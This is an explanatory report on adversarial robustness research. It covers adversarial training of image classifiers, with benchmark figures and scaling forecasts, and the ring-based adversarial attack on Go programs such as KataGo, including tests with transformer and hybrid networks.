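The search in steps 2 and 3 follows the local slope of the loss, so it might settle on a weak attack and miss a much stronger one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The searches ended at altered pictures that were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. A single search therefore usually finds an attack about as strong as the best one found by many searches.

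The second risk is that an update in step 4 might protect against one attack but make the network vulnerable to another, because the worst change depends on the weights. Under Danskin's theorem, if the search has found the true worst case, a small weight update that follows the gradient there also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because ReLU has a sharp corner and the search is only approximate, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

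The search for adversarial examples during training has to be reasonably thorough. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a single large gradient step, it learned to handle that narrow set of altered pictures but had no resistance to an attack with several steps. The објective therefore has to contain something close to the true maximum loss, and adding a few adversarial examples to the training data is not enough.

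### The same design under two objectives

The table compares networks of the same design after ordinary and adversarial training. The digit results come from Mądry and colleagues, and the ImageNet results come from Bai and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 results come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of published networks tested with AutoAttack. WideResNet is a ResNet with wider layers, and the two numbers after its name give its depth and width.

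| Network and pictures | Attack | Ordinary training: ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy | Adversarial training: ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | One gradient step, 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 99.2%, 6.4% | 98.8%, 95.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 94.78%, 0.0% | 92.44%, 67.31% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 76.9%, 0% | 66.8%, 26.4% |

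The digit network also kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

The CIFAR-10 comparison overstates the effect of training against an attacker, because the adversarially trained network was also trained on 20 million computer-generated images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network used only the standard training photographs. RobustBench lists it as a WideResNet-34-10 with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. So the worst-case objective alone can raise robust accuracy from zero to more than 40%, and the rest of the gain requires other improvements.

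Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Where the ordinary accuracy of the same design was known, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 categories. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about 10 points for transformers on ImageNet.

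Accuracy and robustness have improved together on CIFAR-10, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. The 2018 network had an ordinary accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, while the current record-holding network has 93.68% and 73.71%. Much of the ordinary accuracy lost in early robust training was therefore due to limited data and training methods, though robust training still reduces it somewhat.

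### Current records and where the gains came from

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%. That result still led RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first.

MeanSparse adds an operation to the record-holding network that removes small variations in its internal values. AutoAttack measured the modified network's robust accuracy at 75.28%, above the record, and Bunzel still gives this as the top result. But the added operation masks gradients. When evaluators computed the gradients using a smooth approximation of the operation, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

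The best accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial changes of up to 4/255 is 71.0%, up from a previous best of 59.6%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) achieved this with a vision transformer of one billion weights, trained on more than a billion images. The model's accuracy on unaltered images is 83.9%.

The RobustBench entries allow a rough breakdown of the gain of 29.7 points on CIFAR-10 since 2018.

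| What changed | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods, with the same design (WideResNet-34-10) and no added pictures | 44.04% → 58.04% | 14.0 |
| 20 million generated pictures and newer training methods, with a slightly shallower network | 58.04% → 67.31% | 9.3 |
| A larger network (WideResNet-70-16) and 50 million generated pictures | 67.31% → 70.69% | 3.4 |
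| A still larger network (WideResNet-94-16) and 300 million generated pictures | 70.69% → 73.71% | 3.0 |

The breakdown depends on the order of the steps, and the last two steps combine data, network size and computation. Some pairs of entries isolate one factor better. One team raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87% by training it with extra photographs. Another team trained networks of different sizes with a million generated pictures. A small ResNet reached 56.66%, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%, and a WideResNet-106-16 reached 64.58%, so increasing the size beyond the WideResNet-70-16 hardly helped. Rearranging the layers of the WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.4 points to the record at the time.

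Wang, Li and colleagues separated these factors more deliberately on ImageNet. The next table gives robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, and computation relative to the first row.

| Network | Training pictures | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L (larger) | ImageNet | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H (largest) | ImageNet | 11 | 54.9% |
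| ViT-L | With ImageNet-21K, about 13 million pictures | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | With ImageNet-21K, longer training | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | With ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | With DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion pictures, much longer training | 77 | 68.2% |

Replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H gained 0.2 points when training on ImageNet alone but 2.2 points when training on the larger dataset. More varied images helped ViT-L even when the total number of training examples stayed the same. Increasing model size therefore helps more when there is more data, and vice versa, as in ordinary training.

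### A forecast from 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far this approach could go. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted the results to the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A, α and β are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Even with perfectly realistic pictures, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

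The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. With 100 times as much computation, the network should have about nine times as many weights and learn from about eleven times as many pictures. Earlier record holders used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to train a network with less than a third of the weights of one of these. It took the same amount of computation to train and scored about one point higher.

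They then asked whether people could do better than 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team tried to classify those altered pictures and got about 64% right on average. If people got all the other pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. So some of the remaining "errors" on CIFAR-10 come from the definition of the attack, which limits the size of a change but doesn't require the object to remain recognisable.

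The match between 90.46% and the formula's predicted limit is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacker designed the changes to fool the network, not people, and attacking a different network would have produced different pictures. All three judges were study authors. The predicted limit is also an extrapolation, about 16 percentage points above any result so far.

According to the formula, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times the computation used for the record network. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would need better training algorithms and designs, not just more scale.

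Their record has lasted more than two years, which fits the forecast of slow progress but doesn't test the predicted ceiling. Published methods reduce the computation needed for training by far less than a factor of a billion. For example, in *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with ordinary training and switched to adversarial training later. This reduced computation by 8% to 25%, and the networks were at least as robust. The result also suggests that the later adversarial objective can overcome any fragile features the network learns during ordinary training.

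### Attacks that the new objective leaves out

The worst-case objective covers only the changes its designers permit. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply once attackers could make slightly larger changes.

Attackers can also change a picture in ways a network wasn't trained to resist. Wang, Li and colleagues compared networks trained only against attacks that change each value in a picture by at most 4/255. They tested the networks against these attacks and against two other kinds, one limited by the Euclidean length of the change and the other by the sum of the sizes of the individual changes.

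| Network | Largest change per value, 4/255 | Euclidean length, 2 | Sum of changes, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L (convolutional) | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, tested on larger pictures | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g, one billion weights | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 4/255 gives a total change of about 2,360, so a limit of 75 on the total allows only 3% as much. But the attacker can concentrate that change in a few values, for instance by switching 75 of them from 0 to 1, and training included no changes of this kind.

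The three limits differ in difficulty, so the lower numbers in the last column don't directly measure how much robustness fails to carry over. Measuring that fairly would require a network trained against that limit. The rankings are more informative. ConvNeXt-L was more robust than Swin-B to the kind of change used in training, but slightly less robust to the other two. *Auto-ART* (2026) likewise reports that testing ten CIFAR-10 leaderboard networks under several limits exposed failures that the usual test misses.

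Robustness carried over better in the largest network, which was about 13 points ahead of the previous best under both limits not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein also changed the network's design, replacing the layer that cuts a picture into patches with a small stack of convolutions, called a convolutional stem. This improved robustness to the two kinds of change absent from training. A network's design has more influence where the objective doesn't specify what the network should do.

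### A different loss without an attacker

CLIP provides a test of whether any departure from the usual loss makes networks robust. If it does, the attacker is not the important part of adversarial training. CLIP's developers trained it with a contrastive loss on pictures and their captions, rather than on a fixed list of categories. This loss trains the network to match each picture's output more closely to the output for its own caption than to those for other captions.

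CLIP is still easy to fool. Salvatore and colleagues found that, much like an ordinary classifier, it confidently matches a description to far more inputs than there are real pictures that fit. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports how this affects language models that use CLIP to process pictures. On one benchmark, a model with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 75.5 without an attack and 0 under the strongest attack. With six adversarially trained encoders, scores under that attack ranged from 13.2 to 37.6.

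Wang, Li and colleagues also used a contrastive loss, training on captioned pictures from the web. During training, they adversarially altered each picture to make it match its caption less well. Their networks became the most robust on ImageNet, so a contrastive loss is compatible with robustness as long as training includes these worst-case changes. The original CLIP had varied data and a contrastive loss, but these did not make it robust without adversarial training.

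### How much design matters during adversarial training

Architecture makes a measurable difference once models are trained for robustness. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a ViT-B reached 28.81% robust accuracy on ImageNet after a short period of standard adversarial training, while a Swin-B reached 37.91%, a gap of 9.1 points. Better training methods raised them to 34.62% and 38.61%, which cut the gap to 4.0 points. Other teams trained the same architectures for much longer and reached 53.5% and 56.2%, a gap of only 2.7 points. More than half of the original gap therefore came from a training method that suited one architecture better than the other.

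The better design can also depend on scale. Wang, Li and colleagues trained convolutional ConvNeXts and vision transformers by the same method. When they trained on ImageNet alone, the ConvNeXt led 54.2% to 52.5%. With larger networks and 400 million additional images, the transformer led 62.2% to 58.5%.

Small components can matter as much as the choice of network family. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) changed how an adversarially trained ResNet-18 processes the outputs of its neurons, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a combination of attacks rose by 4.99 points. Bai and colleagues gained about nine points on ImageNet by replacing ReLU with GELU.

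In these comparisons, changing the architecture makes a difference of less than one point to about nine points. Adding the attacker to the training objective makes a difference of 26 to 67 points in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons above, partly because of extra data. After ordinary training, architecture makes almost no difference at the usual limits, so these figures don't measure how much of the vulnerability each factor causes.

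### Robust networks and human categories

A network can resist small changes to ordinary pictures and still place category boundaries differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers. Their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that two of the networks classified differently. A search program adjusted the generator's inputs until one network confidently classified the picture as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. The search needed only the networks' outputs, not their gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The researchers produced 1,008 pictures, using six pairs of networks, eight categories and three pictures for every combination. Sixty people each judged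 168 of the pictures, choosing between the two categories and reporting how certain they were.

Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to target it, where guessing would give 50%. The majority judgement of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten judges put in the same category, the networks did no better than chance.

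The average for the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and only one could agree with a given person. No network did clearly better than the others. In a simulation, a network that shared people's category boundaries agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the same pictures. When the researchers took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people slightly better than chance and the transformers did not, but the differences between the four networks were too small to be statistically reliable.

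In a second test, which avoided the built-in average, the researchers showed the pictures to 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

These results are consistent with the networks' measured robustness, because the worst-case objective controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real training pictures, and the generated pictures were not restricted to that region. The results show a limit of the objective but provide little evidence about architecture, since the 17 networks also differed in their data and training methods.

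The study included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. Earlier work with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 suggests that it does. When shown pictures designed to make an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one disagree, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

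## A known weakness of Go programs and what happens when the network is replaced

Go programs misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. People can see and describe this weakness, whereas the altered pictures that fool image classifiers rarely show what the network got wrong. David Wu, who created KataGo, attributed the weakness partly to its convolutional network. Other researchers then tested this idea by building a strong Go program around a transformer.

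### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A lone stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. The liberties of a large group can be far apart, so judging its safety may require looking across the whole board. If a group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, the opponent normally can't capture it, because filling one eye still leaves the other.

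Two opposing groups often lie side by side with neither having two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

Sometimes a group of stones forms a closed ring, trapping enemy stones inside. The same rules apply to this ring as to any other group, and amateurs have little trouble with it.

### How the attacker learned to beat KataGo

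KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue. Wang and colleagues built their attacker from the same parts but trained it differently:

1. The attacker starts with random weights and plays against a copy of KataGo whose weights never change.
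2. It learns only from its own moves, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
3. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires the ability to run the network, but not access to its weights.
4. It first faces an early version of KataGo that doesn't search. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

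The first attacker trained this way won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After only about 20 days of computation on a single graphics processor (20 GPU-days), it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker. That training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and produced the ring-based strategy they call the cyclic attack.

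In a cyclic attack, the attacker sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no way out, but it usually doesn't. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

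The attack still works when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human. The attacker examined 600 positions per move in all these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence, since at 10 million visits it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions, and it loses to human amateurs. Both results suggest that it doesn't win by reading further ahead than KataGo.

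### The same weakness in other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves, and the other programs often played different ones. But the attacker loses to amateurs, and ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, so the attacker should have had no chance against it.

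A person can carry out the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

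Some people already knew that these programs had trouble with rings. Wu, posting on a forum as lightvector, recalled testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on rings a couple of years earlier and finding that both had great difficulty (*Ars Technica article about go*). The new attacker was the first program to deliberately steer games towards such positions.

The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, argues that the programs' similar flaws more likely have one shared cause than separate ones. The programs probably all use convolutional networks, but they also learn in much the same way, mainly by playing against themselves. An attack's transfer between them can't by itself show whether the common cause is the architecture or the training, as with adversarial images that transfer between classifiers.

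### Counting liberties from neighbour to neighbour

Wu proposed that the failure could come from how KataGo's architecture moves information across the board. Its convolutions cover three-by-three areas, so in each layer a point receives information only from the points next to it. Information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

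A network like this could count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. It passes a separate total to the east.

For example, a row of five stones might have 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties. The total passed from west to east is 1 after the first and second stones and 3 after the third and fourth. The fifth stone adds its own 1 to the 3 it receives, which makes 4, the correct number for the group. The middle stone receives 1 from each side and adds its own 2, which also makes 4. After four steps, every stone has the right total, and the totals stop changing because nothing arrives from beyond the ends of the row.

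The method also works on groups with branches, as long as every branch ends. It fails on a ring because the totals keep going around it. For a ring of 12 stones with three liberties altogether, the table shows how many liberties the method gives a stone in the ring that has none of its own.

| Steps | Total from one direction | Total from the other | Liberties counted | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
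| 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 36 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 3 |

Stopping the count earlier wouldn't solve the problem, because a long row needs more steps than a ring of the same length can tolerate. In a straight row of 12 stones, a total needs 11 steps to travel from one end to the other, but after 11 steps the count for the ring is already 6.

This kind of error can lose a game. Suppose the ring has three liberties, the attacker's group inside it has two, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo wins the race if it starts filling liberties now. But if the network counts six or more liberties for the ring, there seems to be no hurry, and KataGo may play elsewhere. After KataGo plays elsewhere twice, the ring has one liberty left while the group inside still has two, so the attacker captures first.

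To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from, or which parts of the ring a total had already passed through. Wu argues that this would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape and such rings appear very often in games.

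The description omits that KataGo's network also uses global pooling, which gives every point a summary of the whole board. That summary doesn't show which stones connect to which, so it wouldn't by itself correct the count.

### What happens when the ring is broken

Wu's evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. In the original position, a ring surrounds an enemy group. In two edited versions, the group is still surrounded, but the stones around it no longer connect into a single ring. KataGo consistently misjudges positions like the original but judges the edited ones correctly. The result is the same whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the group inside.

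Another commenter doubted that liberty counting could fully explain the weakness, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu replied in the edits that the explanation predicts this success, since those problems contain no large ring.

The edited positions are good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error. They are weaker evidence for the counting method, because another faulty way of judging groups could also fail only on rings. They also can't show that convolutions are responsible, since every network compared was convolutional. Wu was more than 70% confident that the account is broadly right. Wu thinks the main reason, even if the details are wrong, is a combination of convolutional networks and too few examples.

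The shortage of examples is an essential part of the explanation. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A method that counts wrongly on rings is therefore right in more than 99.9% of games. Even when it overcounts, lightvector points out, the ring often has enough liberties or eyes to survive.

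This matches the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. If a network lost every game that contained such a ring, its win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, so ordinary training does little to correct the error. But an attacker can produce a ring in nearly every game and win almost all of them through the same error.

How rarely the network encounters rings depends on the training games, not on its architecture. When KataGo's training began to include a few tenths of a percent of games that start from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. A convolutional network can therefore learn at least some of these cases when it is trained on enough of them. According to Wu, the architecture makes the faulty method easy to learn, and the training data do too little to correct it.

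### A transformer trained on its own games

If convolutions are necessary for the failure, a strong program without them should not have it. No such program existed, so Tseng and colleagues trained one. They kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and search, but replaced the convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points, which gives 100 patches for a full-sized board. Information can pass between any two patches within a single layer, so it doesn't have to travel one point at a time.

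Earlier researchers had trained transformers to play Go by copying games played by convolutional networks or people. A transformer that copies convolutional networks might pick up their mistakes. Tseng and colleagues avoided this by training only on games that their own transformers had played against themselves. They began with a 4-layer network, then trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network, starting each of these on games from the smaller networks.

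The whole process took 563 GPU-days, about 3% of the computation used for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. The resulting player was still very strong. Its estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877), and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the third largely because of a weakness that early versions of KataGo also had, which suggests that the two designs may share weaknesses besides the one involving rings.

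Tseng and colleagues then tested the transformer against two versions of the cyclic attacker. The original version, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The other version had trained for a further 409 GPU-days against the transformer. It won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, a setting at which the transformer's estimated rating is above the human record.

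The retrained attacker still wins by capturing a ring, though it tends to put smaller groups inside the ring and fill more of the board. A human expert could copy this version too.

Retraining the attacker against the transformer used nearly three-quarters as much computation as training the transformer itself. With the attacker's original training included, the total was almost five times the transformer's training computation. The original attack on KataGo used only about 14% of KataGo's training computation, because KataGo took far longer to train. The higher ratios for the transformer reflect how briefly it was trained, and they don't show that it was harder to attack.

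### Comparing the transformer with a convolutional control

The transformer and KataGo differ in much more than architecture, including how long each was trained. As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a smaller convolutional network with the same settings. Training took 121 GPU-days, and the network ended up about as strong as their 8-layer transformer.

The attacker retrained against the transformer also did very well against this control, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away as they grew stronger with more training, at least on this scale.

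The control provided one sign that architecture matters. It became vulnerable to the original attacker at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength. But they trained only one network family of each kind under these settings, and the apparent advantage didn't protect the transformer from an attacker trained against it.

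They conclude that convolutional architectures do not cause the weakness, and that the likely causes are self-play training or deep learning more generally. A program that plays only against itself always meets an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. It may settle on a method that works well between the two copies, so that neither learns to build the rings that would expose the error.

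Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would avoid the weakness. Sixteen layers may be too few to follow a long ring around the board. If so, the transformer should do better on smaller boards, where rings are shorter. But it was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, much as KataGo's convolutional network had been on 12-by-12 boards. The researchers also constructed a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that the transformer badly misjudged at 512 visits. A few extra layers are therefore unlikely to be enough, though these results are weaker evidence about a network several times as deep.

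The experiment shows that a Go program can have the weakness without convolutions, though convolutions may still contribute to KataGo's failure. Attention lets a network compare distant points directly, but the network still has to learn to judge rings correctly, and the transformer's own games probably contained very few rings. The two networks could also have learned different faulty methods that fail on the same positions. Nobody has shown that the transformer counts liberties the way Wu describes.

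The result therefore counts against the architectural half of Wu's account as a complete explanation, while leaving the half about scarce examples intact.

### A hybrid network trained on human games

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported a result more favourable to architecture in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, mixes convolutional blocks, which are meant to handle local fights, with transformer blocks, whose attention is meant to connect distant parts of the board. The transformer blocks treat every point separately instead of grouping points into patches.

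For full-sized boards, Ju and colleagues compared two ten-block networks. One was entirely convolutional, and the other had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, placed fourth, seventh and tenth. To save computation, they trained both on the same million games between strong human players on Tygem, an online Go service, instead of using self-play.

They then took positions that already contained a ring from 24 games between the cyclic attacker and KataGo. The original attacker played each network 30 times from each position, for 720 games per network. To avoid losing the ring, a network had to recognise the danger and find the right sequence of moves.

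| Measure | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's success rate | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in judging who will own the ring's stones | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Wins against four KataGo networks, equal thinking time | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The hybrid cut the attacker's success rate by about two-thirds. Both networks learned from the same games, so this is good evidence that a network's design affects how well it handles rings. The hybrid also did better on ladders, long zigzag chases that can cross the whole board. This supports the idea that attention helped it use distant information, and that the improvement wasn't specific to rings.

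The second row of the table shows that the hybrid still evaluated rings poorly. Each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's error of 2.58 means that it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. The hybrid's error of 1.07 is much lower, but still no better than predicting 0 everywhere. Because this figure is an average over positions, the hybrid may have evaluated some rings well and others badly.

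The convolutional network had learned only from human games, yet it lost most of its games from ring positions and confidently misjudged who would own the stones. A Go network can therefore have this weakness without self-play training. Large rings are also rare in human games, so scarce examples remain a possible cause for both kinds of training. Self-play could still make the problem worse, because Ju and colleagues didn't train the same two networks by self-play for comparison.

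### Why the two replacement tests disagree

The transformer and the hybrid faced very different tests.

| | Tseng and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer, no convolutional blocks | Seven convolutional and three transformer blocks |
| Training games | The transformers' own games | One million human games |
| Attacker | Retrained against the transformer | Original, trained against KataGo |
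| Start of each game | Ordinary opening | Position that already contains a ring |
| Attacker's success rate | 78% | 23.91% |

The most important difference is that Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker. The original attacker won only 2.5% of its games against the pure transformer, and 78% after training against that network, although the number of visits also rose between those tests. The hybrid's 23.91% measures resistance to an attack designed for another network, and nobody knows how much would survive an attack adapted to the hybrid.

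The 2.5% and 23.91% figures aren't comparable with each other either. The attacker first had to get the transformer to build a ring, while the tests of the hybrid started with one already on the board. Starting there is a sensible way to test whether a network understands rings, but it doesn't test whether the network would avoid building a dangerous one. It also restricts the test to shapes that worked against KataGo, and the attacker that retrained against the transformer found different ones.

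A pure transformer's failure on rings doesn't prove that a good hybrid would fail equally often, because the designs also differ in ways that might matter. In Ju and colleagues' tests on nine-by-nine boards, a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, while an all-convolutional one won 54.60% and the best hybrid won 60.80%. Convolutions seem useful for playing well, and adding attention to them may work better than replacing them.

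A fairer comparison would train a hybrid and a convolutional network by self-play until they were equally strong, then train a new attacker against each with the same amount of computation. If the attacker needed much more training to beat the hybrid, or could not beat it at all, the architecture would matter for robustness to newly trained attackers, not only for performance on a fixed set of positions. Neither team ran this experiment.

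### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo has since moved towards transformers. The release notes for its May 2026 version, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them, although the playing engine could not yet run them. Later that year, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo released a new transformer-based network design. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, switched to the strongest of these networks and reports significantly better analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

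Neither announcement mentions ring positions or attacks, and it appears that no one has published a test of the new networks for this weakness. Better reading of ordinary fights would not show that the weakness is gone, because KataGo's earlier networks had it despite being superhuman in ordinary games. A first check would be simple, because the positions that Ju and colleagues used are public and a skilled player can carry out the attack by hand.

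A good result on those positions would still be hard to attribute to the transformer design. KataGo's training games have included ring positions since December 2022, so a new network trained on those games would have had many more rings in its training data than the programs in the earlier experiments did. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of the training data would require training a convolutional network on the same games, then training a new attacker against each network.

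## Changing how game-playing programs are trained

Replacing KataGo's convolutions with a transformer did not remove the ring weakness, so the next possible cause to examine is training. But a misspecified objective is hard to blame in Go. An ordinary classifier's loss takes no account of attackers, while a Go program learns by playing against an opponent that plays to win, and its objective, winning, is exactly what its designers want.

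Perfect play in Go would also be unexploitable. The game has no hidden information or chance, and the usual scoring rules prevent draws, so one side can force a win from any position. A perfect program could lose only when it started on the losing side, so an opponent who played each colour equally often could beat it in at most half the games. Tseng and colleagues note that Go therefore has no built-in conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance, unlike the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

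The gap is in the examples, the other part of the training objective. KataGo's network learns to predict the winner and the moves its search selects. Training reduces its average error over positions from games between copies of itself, so positions that neither copy steers into add nothing to that average. If both copies overrate large rings, neither tries to capture one, and their games don't correct the error. An attacker seeks out such positions, so a program can be unexploitable only if it also plays well in positions it would never choose.

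### Rock-paper-scissors

Self-play that covers every possible move can also fail. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each new copy of a program might learn the best reply to the copy before it.

| Copy | Always plays | Result against the previous copy | Loses every game to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | Wins every game | Scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins every game | Rock |
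| 4 | Rock | Wins every game | Paper |

Each copy beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first, so beating the previous copy doesn't show that the program has improved. No copy ever plays the only unexploitable strategy in rock-paper-scissors, which is to choose at random with each move equally likely.

Learning in small steps doesn't solve the problem. If a program plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, paper wins 40% of games against it and loses 30%. Training therefore makes paper more common, until scissors becomes the better reply, and then rock. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes the general result for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Simple gradient learning circles the unexploitable strategy without reaching it, although the average of the strategies along the way does converge to it. In the table, averaging the first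 three copies gives each move exactly a third of the time. But developers of deep-learning programs normally keep the last network, not an average of all the strategies from training.

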